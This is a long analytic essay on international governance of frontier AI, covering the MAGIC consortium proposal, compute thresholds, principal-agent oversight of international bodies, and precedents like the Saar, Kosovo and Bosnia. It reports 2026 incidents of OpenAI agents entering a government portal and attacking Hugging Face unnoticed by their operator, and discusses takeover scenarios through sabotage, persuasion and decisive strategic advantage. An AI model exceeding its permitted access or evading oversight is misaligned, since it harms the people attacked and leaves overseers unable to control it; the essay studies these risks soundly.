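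Maastricht is therefore a better example of operational authority than of ultimate control. It does suggest why states might let an AI body decide some things alone. If a training run becomes dangerous, the engineers on duty have to act before a committee of ambassadors can meet. But delegating such decisions is safe for governments in air traffic control because each instruction concerns one aircraft for a short time, and a bad controller does not become harder to replace by directing more flights. An AI body would accumulate models, data and expertise as it worked, which could make it harder to replace.

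### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an AI body with a more exclusive field than any of these. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of work. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computation. Its members would ban such training everywhere else, require cloud computing companies to block it, and check that other members were doing the same. The American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority had a similar aim for dangerous nuclear work.

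MAGIC would work at one highly secure site, or possibly a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Hausenloy and colleagues want the systems cut off from the internet, the researchers divided into compartments and given background checks, and prison sentences for those who leak secrets. Any state could join and share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only a small vetted group would see the most sensitive research. The scientists would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe, building more capable ones only if they succeeded and stopping if they could not.

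The Danube opinion suggests how such a body could coexist with a host state. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible location for MAGIC. On the Court's reasoning, MAGIC alone would decide which models to train and when to stop a run, while Singapore would keep its building codes, labour law and control of the electricity grid. If a shortage forced Singapore to ration power to all large users, it would be regulating its own grid, much as Romania regulated its quays. If Singapore cut off MAGIC alone, MAGIC would have at least a good legal argument that the host was obstructing its function and that it had an implied right to object.

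The line between functions would be much harder to draw for AI than it was on the river at Galatz, where anyone on the bank could see whether a ship was moving or moored. Training a model is less distinct from using it, because developers keep training models after the first large run, give finished models more computation to reason with, and use the output of large models to train small ones. A company could also divide its work into steps that each stayed under the limit. Even for two river ports, the Permanent Court admitted that it could not settle the details, and that the parties would need special regulations and might have to readjust them from time to time.

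*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations addressed to the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023, proposes two limits on training AI models. Above a lower "danger threshold", companies could train models only if they convinced a regulator that the risks were acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC could train them. MAGIC itself would set the higher threshold and lower it as better algorithms made models more capable for the same computation.

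There is a sound technical reason to let MAGIC change the threshold, since a fixed limit would catch less and less. But this would give MAGIC a power that the Danube Commission never had. The great powers decided how far up the river the Commission's authority went, whereas MAGIC could extend its own field by lowering the threshold. If the threshold were low enough, MAGIC would control a large part of the world's AI industry, and its function would no longer be narrow. Member states would surely want a vote on each change, which would give them back some of the last word. Miotti also wants emergency systems that let political leaders halt training or withdraw a deployed model. His version of MAGIC would overrule any one state within its field but would still answer to its members' leaders when they acted together.

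### What the 2023 threshold would mean now

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and Miotti recommended the same figure, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. The limit was already low when they proposed it, since GPT-4, released in March 2023, had used about twenty times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit. Developers rarely publish these figures, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably used even more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the level at which MAGIC's designers would have banned training.

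The limit has also become easy to reach. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP needs a thousandth of the computation in the earlier example of a state leaving an AI treaty, or about 29,000 chip-days on Nvidia H100s. A company with 1,000 chips could finish in a month. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.4 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of a similar type, using roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

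In 2023 the policy was aimed at a small number of organisations. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the researcher Lennart Heim, who estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Inspectors could plausibly watch 30 organisations. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP today would cover many more, including universities and medium-sized companies, and it would not affect models above the limit that people have already downloaded.

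Negotiators could choose a higher number, such as $10^{27}$ FLOP. That would cut the list of organisations back to a few and make large data centres the main thing to inspect. But companies and national governments would keep control of today's most capable models and somewhat more capable ones. MAGIC would have very little say until the next generation of AI, over which it would have the last word.

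### States that never joined

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a ban among MAGIC's members would not make training illegal in a country that stayed out. Mining on the ocean floor is the closest current test of this problem.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, treats the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". Only the International Seabed Authority may grant rights to mine them. The convention also provides for an operating body, the Enterprise, to mine the seabed on the Authority's behalf, but it has never mined anything.

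The United States objected to the seabed rules and did not sign. In 1980 it had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters. Several other industrial states passed similar laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. This pressure led to a second agreement in 1994, which removed the duty to transfer mining technology, required the Enterprise to operate on commercial terms and, in effect, reserved the United States a seat on the Authority's council. Most of the other holdouts then joined, but the United States did not, although it had won most of what it asked for.

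For thirty years this mattered little, because nobody was ready to mine commercially. On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up licensing under the 1980 act. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to collect metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm already held exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that mining outside the convention would break international law. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

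The American government carried on, and in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles the applications, finalised a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company promptly filed for a larger area. It had published a plan to begin commercial production in late 2027.

The legal argument resembles the one over the Galatz–Braila stretch. The Authority's supporters say that almost every state has accepted the seabed rules, so the rules now bind every state as custom. The United States replies that mining is a freedom of the high seas, which it never gave up. Negulesco's argument was similar. But Romania had later ratified treaties that the judges could read as consent, and the United States has ratified no such treaty on the seabed.

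The Authority still has some influence. It can threaten the firm's existing contracts, and its members can refuse to let the minerals into their ports or refineries. These measures make it harder to go around the Authority and may put off investors. But they do not give it the last word over a determined outside state with a navy, a large market and its own licensing law.

An outsider would do more damage to an AI monopoly than to a shared lighthouse or a seabed mining regime. A ship from a non-member state could use the Cape Spartel light without dimming it, and a company that mines one patch of seabed leaves other patches for the Authority's contractors. MAGIC's safety case, however, depends on having no rivals. Its researchers would deliberately work slowly and stop when they could not prove that a model was safe. A capable state that stayed out and kept going could overtake MAGIC within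 a few years, and the members would then have to choose between following their own rules and keeping up.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that members stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that do not sign or do not comply. Miotti adds diplomatic sanctions, and technical help for states that join. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, an export ban could work well against most countries. It would work much less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and it could hardly work against the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips that other countries want. The Trump administration has already rejected international schemes to govern AI. Hausenloy and colleagues say they are leaving political feasibility aside, though they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans.

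The MAGIC proposal cites a more hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with states outside the agreement, and eventually every state joined. But manufacturers had substitutes that did much the same job, so countries gave up fairly little by joining. A state that gave up frontier training would need something comparable in return. The proposal offers a share of the scientific and economic benefits, which may be a very good deal for a small country with no AI industry. The United States and China, however, would give up their leading positions for benefits that MAGIC might take years to produce.

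## The view that whoever runs very capable AI gains ultimate control

Under the first two views, member states can still stop an organisation if they act together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how they might lose that ability if the first project to build AGI got so far ahead that no group of governments could force it to do anything. Such a project could become a "de facto world government", even if its founders had only meant to set up a laboratory.

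### From laboratory to world government

Forethought assumes that developers can *align* AGI, meaning they can make it pursue the aims they choose. If they can't, running the AI doesn't give anyone control. Miotti, who earlier wanted MAGIC to have the sole right to train the largest models, thinks this failure is the main danger. In Persuasion in 2026, he calls superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than people, "the ultimate principal-agent problem". He wants an international ban on it because he sees no technical way for people to stay in charge.

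If alignment works, somebody has to decide whom or what the AI obeys. Developers can write a constitution describing how the model should behave, but it will be unclear in some cases and will need amending. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say on how to interpret and amend it. By default, the board would then control the AI and any later systems the project built. The founders could choose differently, for instance by training the AI to refuse certain orders from the board, so this premise depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

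Forethought then supposes an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the cycle repeats. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence and a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, or disarm other countries without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from catching up. All this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders, none of which we yet know, according to Forethought.

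The project could still give power back by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but it would be free to refuse. The member states would keep their legal right to close the project but would have no way to enforce it. By the physical test, the project would have ultimate control.

Forethought presents its argument as tentative. It considers an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but calls its list of what the project might do speculative and says it holds its policy recommendations weakly. It also describes the note as work in progress, from a line of research that the author doesn't plan to continue. Its claim about a decisive lead has a large exception, "unless quickly checked by other actors".

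Because the argument has several conditions, its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Suppose alignment has a 70% chance of succeeding, and each later step has the same chance if the earlier ones hold: the board controls the AI, the intelligence explosion is large enough, and nobody restrains the project in time. The chance of all four is $0.7^4$, or about 24%. These numbers are only an illustration. Someone could think the outcome unlikely and still want negotiators to plan for it.

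The exception for outside checks applies least to a multinational project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got the model weights. A multinational project would be harder to pressure in these ways because it would have more military power behind it and fewer potential adversaries, and its members might include every country in the chip supply chain.

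An international project could therefore make a world government more likely. Forethought still prefers an international project to a national one, because if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within the project. It wants a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim agreement that the members would renegotiate after some years. The main safeguard would then come from the project's own board instead of from outside the project.

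### Who would be in charge of the project

If governments appoint the board and can dismiss it, and the AI obeys the board, then those governments jointly keep ultimate control. A single member might be unable to leave on useful terms, but that is close to the second view. The members would lose control altogether only if it passed to someone else, such as delegates who stop following their governments' instructions, a director who runs the AI in practice, or the engineers who train it.

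Forethought describes how this could happen in a company. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the company had AGI. The director of an international project could try the same things. So the third view depends a good deal on how well states can supervise an organisation that knows more than they do.

### How states supervise their organisations

Political scientists study this question with principal-agent theory, borrowed largely from economics. The theory deals with agents whose interests may differ from their principal's, as a manager's may differ from those of a company's owner. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied it to international organisations, with states as the principals. They use "agent" and "delegation" more loosely than Sarooshi does. An organisation can be an agent in their sense without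 any legal power to bind its members.

They do insist that a principal must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. The US Congress can remove a president through impeachment, but this alone doesn't make it the president's principal. It becomes one when, for example, it authorises him to write environmental regulations and can later withdraw that permission. By this definition, the members of an AI project would stop being principals once they could no longer revoke its powers. The theory can help explain how they might reach that point, but it is less useful for explaining what would happen afterwards.

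Hawkins and colleagues use *agency slack* to mean unwanted independence, where an agent puts in too little effort or shifts policy towards its own preferences. They distinguish the freedom that principals deliberately give an agent from the freedom it has in practice. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little independence in practice because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. An AI project might have the opposite problem if its rules were strict but nobody outside could tell whether the staff followed them.

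Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, list four ways principals can limit an agent's unwanted independence: writing its terms carefully, screening appointees, requiring reports, and setting up several agents with opposing interests. Principals can also punish an agent afterwards, usually by cutting its budget or refusing to reappoint people.

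These tools all work less well when the agent knows far more than its principals. Negotiators will struggle to write a precise mandate if they can't predict what next year's models will do. To screen candidates for chief scientist, governments would need advice from the few people who have trained frontier models, many of whom would be the candidates' former colleagues. Reports help only if readers can tell what is missing. Rival teams within the project may have learned the same methods and overlook the same problems. A finance ministry that wants to cut the budget has to ask the project which cuts would make its models unsafe. Threatening to cut the budget would also be less effective if the project earned its own income by selling AI services.

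Outsiders can give governments some of the information they lack. Lake and McCubbins (2006) argue in *The logic of delegation to international organizations* that non-governmental organisations may provide information that states need to delegate successfully. For example, a development bank's critics can visit a dam it funded and talk to the people who were displaced. But a project like MAGIC, with a sealed site and prison sentences for leaks, would shut out most such critics. The secrecy that protects the weights would therefore make governments more dependent on what the staff told them.

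The WHO's response to the SARS epidemic shows how expertise can turn into authority. Cortell and Peterson note that the WHO did not issue travel warnings before the epidemic. In April 2003 it advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Toronto, then withdrew the advice about a week later after Canada protested strongly. Two years later its members adopted health regulations that allowed it to act on reports from sources other than governments. Cortell and Peterson find that the staff needed the support of some member states but still moved policy towards their preferences as medical professionals. The engineers in an AI project might gain new powers in the same way during an emergency that only they understood.

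Other international organisations behave as the WHO did. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of features that were associated with slack. Both included staffing rules that favoured the organisation over its members. One also included wide access to third parties, and the other included extensive authority and a vague mandate. A joint AI project with a large technical staff, broad powers and instructions to develop "safe and beneficial AI" could easily fit the second.

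But Heldt and colleagues could not observe slack directly. They inferred it when states hired an outside evaluator, created an oversight committee, or cut an organisation's budget or staff. They acknowledge that states make cuts for other reasons and that some slack goes unpunished. An organisation that deceived its members well enough, which is the case that matters most for AI, would therefore look obedient in their data.

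Tighter supervision may not be enough either. *More control–less agency slack?* (Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein, 2024) challenges the assumption that more control reliably reduces slack, because organisations differ in how much effort they put into evading control. The attitudes of an AI project's staff, and perhaps of its models, could matter as much as the number of inspectors.

States sometimes regain control of international organisations. In 1993 a UN inspection report criticised the WHO's work on local health systems, after which member states froze its regular budget and major donors cut their funding. Heldt's *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) compares the WHO in the 1990s with the European Commission during the eurozone crisis of 2015. It concludes that states recover control more easily when the organisation is less fragmented and when states can monitor it centrally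 and make credible threats, such as budget cuts.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that designing effective delegation to an international body isn't inherently harder than designing it for a domestic one. This is a good reason to doubt that international bodies usually escape their members' control. It is less reassuring about a body with superintelligence, because states have never had to supervise an organisation that could resist being closed.

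### The Frankenstein problem

States may be too afraid of runaway organisations. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, compares states with the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel, who makes a living creature and then can't control it. States want an organisation to have enough authority to be useful, but the more they give it, the more it could harm their interests. Its members can control it if they all act together, but it can often act on its own when they disagree. (A journal version, *International Organizations and the Frankenstein Problem*, followed in 2013.)

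Unlike Frankenstein, governments know about the risk before they start, and Guzman thinks they may take too many precautions. He uses this fear to explain why there are so many international organisations, why their scope varies so widely, and why states limit their influence on international law. He finds that states do let organisations take action themselves, but in pursuit of well-defined goals that don't require broad policy decisions. The WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox had such a goal, and everyone could tell when it had succeeded.

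Training frontier AI would require broad policy decisions throughout, such as what the model obeys, who may use it and when it is too dangerous to release. If Guzman is right, states would be reluctant to leave these choices to an organisation's staff. They might create an AI body but require unanimous consent for every large training run, or lend it so few chips that it could only study models that companies had already surpassed.

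A body this weak would not take over the world, but it would also do little to stop others from doing so, and a company or a single government might get the decisive lead instead. Guzman's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an international body would gain ultimate control, but it hardly bears on whether anyone else could.

His states can also guard only against dangers they foresee. A government that joined a modest research institute might not have asked for the safeguards it would want for a superintelligence project. If the institute's models improved much faster than expected, the members would have to add those safeguards later, when the institute's staff would have more leverage.

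### How late people find out

An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly operators and governments learn what AI systems have done. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks on its own) entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

For at least 44 of those days, the company did not know what its agent had done. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A treaty could shorten the reporting delay by requiring operators to report incidents within a day. But operators can only report incidents they have noticed, and noticing them sooner would take better monitoring of the agents.

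OpenAI found out faster after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, as it explained in a technical report that August. This fits Lake and McCubbins' point about outside information, though here the outsider was the company attacked.

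This evidence is limited because OpenAI is a private company, with no inspectors from member states in its offices. An international project might have closer supervision, or its secrecy might make matters worse. Two incidents are also far too few to establish a typical delay. The public record leaves out incidents that nobody detected, and probably some that a company caught within minutes.

The incidents suggest that states cannot rely on prompt notice, but neither shows an operator gaining power over a government. They are also evidence against part of the third view, because a company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can hardly use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

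### How fast a lead could grow

A reporting delay matters more if the project is pulling ahead quickly. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI begins to multiply the speed of its research by a factor $m$. If the rival gets the same boost six months later, it is still six months behind in calendar time, but the leader has by then made progress that would have taken $6m$ months at the old speed.

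If $m$ is 2, the lead equals a year of ordinary research. If $m$ is 10, it equals five years, and a delay of 84 days would conceal more than two years' worth of progress. The lead would be larger if the rival never got the boost or if $m$ kept rising, and smaller if the rival stole the weights or copied the methods.

Two laboratories published measurements in September 2026 that bear on $m$. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic had its own models make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities.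 Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, added that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Neither laboratory's result translates directly into a speed-up. For a rough guide, imagine that AI does a share $s$ of the work in no time at all, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by

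$$m = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

With Anthropic's figure of 26%, $m$ is about 1.35, so a six-month lead is equivalent to about eight months of ordinary research. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to check results and experiments have to wait for chips.

This formula also shows why people disagree about the same figures. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and someone who expects it to continue will think an intelligence explosion is close. But most of the acceleration comes when AI does nearly all the work. Research goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last tenth may include the tasks that are hardest to speed up, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing and waiting months for a large training run to finish. OpenAI hopes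 to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a much better test of whether these tasks hold progress back.

### From better models to power over others

Even a large research lead might not give a project much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate stages, each with its own delays. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. The larger changes come only when people adapt how they work.

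Electricity followed this pattern in manufacturing. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took decades. Reliability is another obstacle. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be very useful for writing software, but a project to disarm a nuclear power would need a much higher success rate.

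Slow adoption is a strong objection to some of Forethought's examples. A project could not automate almost the whole economy, or equip an army, without factories, raw materials and a lot of cooperation from people outside the project. The objection is weaker against sabotage and persuasion, since a project can break into its rivals' computers without waiting for them to adopt AI. Miotti quotes the head of US Cyber Command as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

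Yet having Mythos did not free Anthropic from government control. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. According to Miotti, this forced the company to disable both. Forethought would expect a government to prevail over a private company at this stage. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that an operator gains ultimate control as soon as its model can defeat a government's computer security.

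An AI project also depends on hardware that it can't make itself. Miotti points out that almost all of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan by TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. He uses this dependence to argue that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence, but it would also limit a joint project that tried to defy its members. Even if the Netherlands belonged to the project, ASML's factories would still be on Dutch soil, and the Dutch government could stop their exports. Forethought's worry about a consortium that includes the whole supply chain is therefore strongest if the members stay united.

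An embargo would take time to work, because the project could keep using the chips it already had to run its models and look for better algorithms. Suppliers would have plenty of time to stop a project that needed several years of new data centres to gain its lead, but they might not if a year of better algorithms on existing machines was enough. Miotti himself expects algorithms to improve and chips to become more efficient, which would weaken this check within a few years. Cutting off the electricity would be much quicker, but usually only the state where the data centre stands can do that without an attack.

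## What happened when international bodies governed territory

International officials have sometimes governed whole territories, with their own courts, police and taxes. They had more of the ordinary means of holding on to power than the director of an AI laboratory would have. If day-to-day authority tends to turn into ultimate control, that should have happened in at least some of these territories. The most useful evidence is how each mandate ended, or why it hasn't ended, because ultimate control matters most when people disagree about whether to end the arrangement.

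| Territory | Who governed day to day | Who held sovereignty | Who could lawfully end the arrangement | Who in fact settled the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar Basin, 1920–1935 | A League of Nations commission | Germany, on the usual reading | The League's Council, after a local vote | The voters |
| Kosovo, since 1999 | The UN until 2008, then Kosovo's own government | Serbia until 2008, disputed since | The UN Security Council | Kosovo's leaders, with NATO states behind them |
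| Bosnia, since 1995 | Bosnian governments, which a High Representative can overrule | Bosnia | The states that oversee the peace agreement | Nobody yet, though the United States has the most influence |
| Gaza, since 2025 | Israel and Hamas, each in its own part | Disputed | The UN Security Council, or nobody if the mandate lapses after 2027 | Nobody yet, though Israel decides who enters |

### The Saar: a trustee with a deadline

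The Saar Basin is a coal-mining region on Germany's border with France. After the First World War, France wanted its coal as compensation for the French mines that German troops had wrecked. The Treaty of Versailles gave France the Saar mines, but nearly all of the region's roughly 800,000 inhabitants were German, and Britain and the United States opposed a French annexation. As a compromise, Germany gave up the government of the Saar to the League of Nations "in the capacity of trustee". After fifteen years, the inhabitants would vote on which sovereignty they wanted to live under. Because Germany had not given up the territory itself, lawyers usually regarded the Saar as still German.

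The League's Council appointed a commission of five people, each for a year at a time, to govern the Saar. One was French, one came from the Saar, and the other three could be neither French nor German. The commission decided by majority vote and had all the powers the German authorities had held, including the power to dismiss officials. From 1922 the Saarlanders elected an assembly, but it could only advise.

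The commission's first chairman, Victor Rault, was French and favoured France. When the miners went on strike in 1923, the commission decreed prison terms of up to five years for people who disparaged the League or the peace treaty. Britain objected, the commission dropped the decree, and the League's Council called the commissioners in to explain themselves. From 1926 the chairmen were Canadian or British. The Council supervised the commission fairly effectively, partly because Britain, one of the Council's most powerful members, was paying attention.

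The vote took place on 13 January 1935, when Hitler had been in power for two years. Saarlanders could choose Germany, France or continued League rule. Nazi supporters intimidated their opponents during the campaign, and the League brought in 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to keep order. About 91% of voters chose Germany, 9% chose the League and fewer than 1% chose France.

The Saar vote did not bind the League. The treaty required the League's Council to decide the territory's future "taking into account" what the voters wanted, but allowed it to divide the territory. Four days after the vote, the Council gave all of the Saar to Germany, which took over on 1 March. The commission had governed for fifteen years, and voters had been given the option of keeping it, but it left without resisting.

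The Saar handover was easy in some ways, because everyone had known the end date since 1919, Germany was ready to take over, and no great power wanted to contest the result. But it was a disaster for the people who had fled to the Saar to escape the Nazis and now had to flee again. The negotiators at Versailles had fixed the date without knowing what kind of government Germany would have by then. A treaty that promised to hand an AI project's models to national governments in fifteen years would carry the same risk.

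An international administration can also hand over a territory without properly consulting its people. The UN governed West New Guinea for seven months after the Netherlands gave it up in 1962, then passed it to Indonesia. The transfer agreement promised the inhabitants a choice about their future. In 1969 Indonesia selected about a thousand representatives, who were put under heavy pressure and voted unanimously to stay part of Indonesia. The UN General Assembly took note of the result. The great powers had been willing to let voters decide in the Saar, but the Papuans had no such support.

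### Why the Kosovo mandate outlived UN rule

In 1999 Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks over Yugoslav forces' violence against the Albanians, and Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. In Resolution 1244, adopted on 10 June, the UN Security Council reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity but authorised a UN mission to run Kosovo until a political process had settled its status.

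The mission, UNMIK, interpreted its powers very broadly. Its first regulation, in July 1999, gave it "all legislative and executive authority with respect to Kosovo", along with the administration of the courts. The Secretary-General's special representative alone exercised this authority and could remove any official or judge. Within months the mission was keeping its budget in German marks, although Kosovo was legally part of Yugoslavia, which used the dinar.

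Serbia's title had surprisingly little effect on how the mission governed. Serbia and Montenegro, as Yugoslavia had become, ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 2004 without excluding Kosovo. One might think that the convention then applied there. But as Knoll (2008), in *Rights Without Remedies*, explains, UNMIK's officials denied that Serbia's treaties automatically bound the mission, because its mandate came separately from the Security Council. UNMIK did apply a long list of human rights treaties, but through its own regulations. Knoll complains that the legal framework set no limits on the mission's powers, and that people in Kosovo lacked a protection that Serbia was increasingly accepting. (Courts later had to decide who answered for the mission's conduct.)

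From 2001, UNMIK gradually handed powers to elected local institutions but kept the right to overrule them. In March 2004 riots killed 19 people and helped persuade Western governments that they could not leave Kosovo's status open much longer. The UN's envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, recommended in 2007 that Kosovo become independent under international supervision. Russia made clear that it would veto this in the Security Council, and in July the Western governments gave up on a resolution. Kosovo's leaders declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008. In June they brought in a constitution that gave UNMIK no part in the government.

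UNMIK's mandate survived all this because of one clause in Resolution 1244. The Council set up the mission for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". To end it, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The resolution is Serbia's best legal argument that Kosovo is still Serbian, and Russia supports Serbia, so Western governments cannot repeal it. But Serbia and Russia cannot use it to restore UN rule, because the United States, Britain or France would veto any attempt to enforce it.

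In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law, but it also treated Resolution 1244 as still in force. Around a hundred states recognise Kosovo, but Serbia does not. UNMIK was still reporting to the Security Council in 2025, seventeen years after Kosovo's own ministers had taken over most of its work. Knoll, writing soon after independence, noted that the international administration still had authority over some aspects of justice and law enforcement, but this authority shrank as other institutions took them on.

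The Security Council had ultimate control of the mandate under the legal test, but the mandate stopped determining who governed Kosovo. UNMIK lost control there because most people wanted independence and the main NATO governments, whose soldiers kept order, supported it. If those governments had opposed independence, Kosovo's leaders would probably have had to wait.

### Owning a territory and running it

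Lawyers have long separated ownership of land from control over it. In 1903 Cuba leased Guantánamo Bay to the United States under an agreement that left Cuba with "ultimate sovereignty" and gave the United States "complete jurisdiction and control". Cuba's government has wanted the bay back since the 1959 revolution, but a 1934 treaty lets the lease continue until both sides agree to end it or the United States leaves.

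The international lawyer Ralph Wilde uses this distinction between title and control in *International Territorial Administration* (2008). An organisation that runs a territory takes control without claiming title, which is one reason states find the arrangement acceptable. Germany could tolerate League rule in the Saar more easily than it could have tolerated a French governor, because the League was never going to annex the territory.

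Wilde thinks states use international administration to deal with two kinds of problem. A *sovereignty problem* is a dispute about who should control a territory, such as the one between France and Germany over the Saar. A *governance problem* is a belief that the local people cannot or will not govern the territory well. Kosovo had both, because Serbs and Albanians disagreed about who should rule it and the UN wanted to set up new courts, a police force and a parliament there.

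Wilde criticizes how easily outsiders see governance problems. Colonial powers also claimed to rule people for those people's own good until they were ready to rule themselves. Wilde groups the UN missions with colonial trusteeship, despite the missions' better intentions. He doubts that good intentions can justify them now that peoples have a legal right to self-determination.

Knoll's book *The Legal Status of Territories Subject to Administration by International Organisations* (2008) puts more weight on the population. He treats the international administration as a trustee that governs for the inhabitants while the territory's final status is undecided. The formal sovereign keeps its title but can't exercise it, because the trustee's authority doesn't come from the sovereign. UNMIK, the trustee in Kosovo, was both an organ of the UN, which had promised to respect Yugoslavia's borders,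 and the government of people who mostly wanted to leave Yugoslavia.

Those jobs became harder to combine the longer UNMIK stayed. It could hardly succeed as a government without building a parliament, a budget and a police force, but these were almost bound to make Kosovo more capable of independence. Knoll's account therefore explains how an administrator may change who ends up with a territory just by governing it, even if it has no wish to take the territory for itself, which the distinction between title and control leaves out.

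### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia is the clearest example of a governance problem without a dispute over which state the territory belonged to. It has been a sovereign member of the UN since 1992. The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended its civil war and divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Serb-majority Republika Srpska. The agreement also provided for a High Representative, who would oversee its civilian side and have the final say on how to interpret it.

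The High Representative's original powers in Bosnia turned out to be too weak, because politicians from the three main ethnic groups could block almost everything. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that oversees the Dayton agreement, met in Bonn and endorsed much wider powers, which let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss officials, including elected ones.

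The early High Representatives used these "Bonn powers" often. Carlos Westendorp imposed a citizenship law within days of receiving them, and chose the national flag in 1998 when parliament couldn't agree on one. In 1999 he removed the elected president of Republika Srpska. Paddy Ashdown, a later High Representative, dismissed or barred about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in a single day in June 2004, mainly for failing to help arrest war crimes suspects. Bosnia had its own parliament, courts and ministers throughout, but none of them could overrule the High Representative.

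The office was supposed to be temporary. In 2008 the Council's steering board set five objectives and two conditions for closing it, known as the "5+2 agenda". One objective is to settle which level of government owns state property such as former army barracks. At the end of October 2026, the office reported no progress on the agenda over the previous six months, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. A local party that benefits from the deadlock can keep the conditions unmet and then complain that the office is still open.

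RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* describes an October 2026 report in which the government of Republika Srpska asked the Security Council to close the Office of the High Representative and cancel the laws that High Representatives had imposed. The report rejected the 5+2 agenda as having no legal basis. In May, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Bosnia and Herzegovina's future cannot be held hostage by divisive politics* (2026) had argued that a High Representative with full powers remained essential until Bosnia had met the conditions for closing the office.

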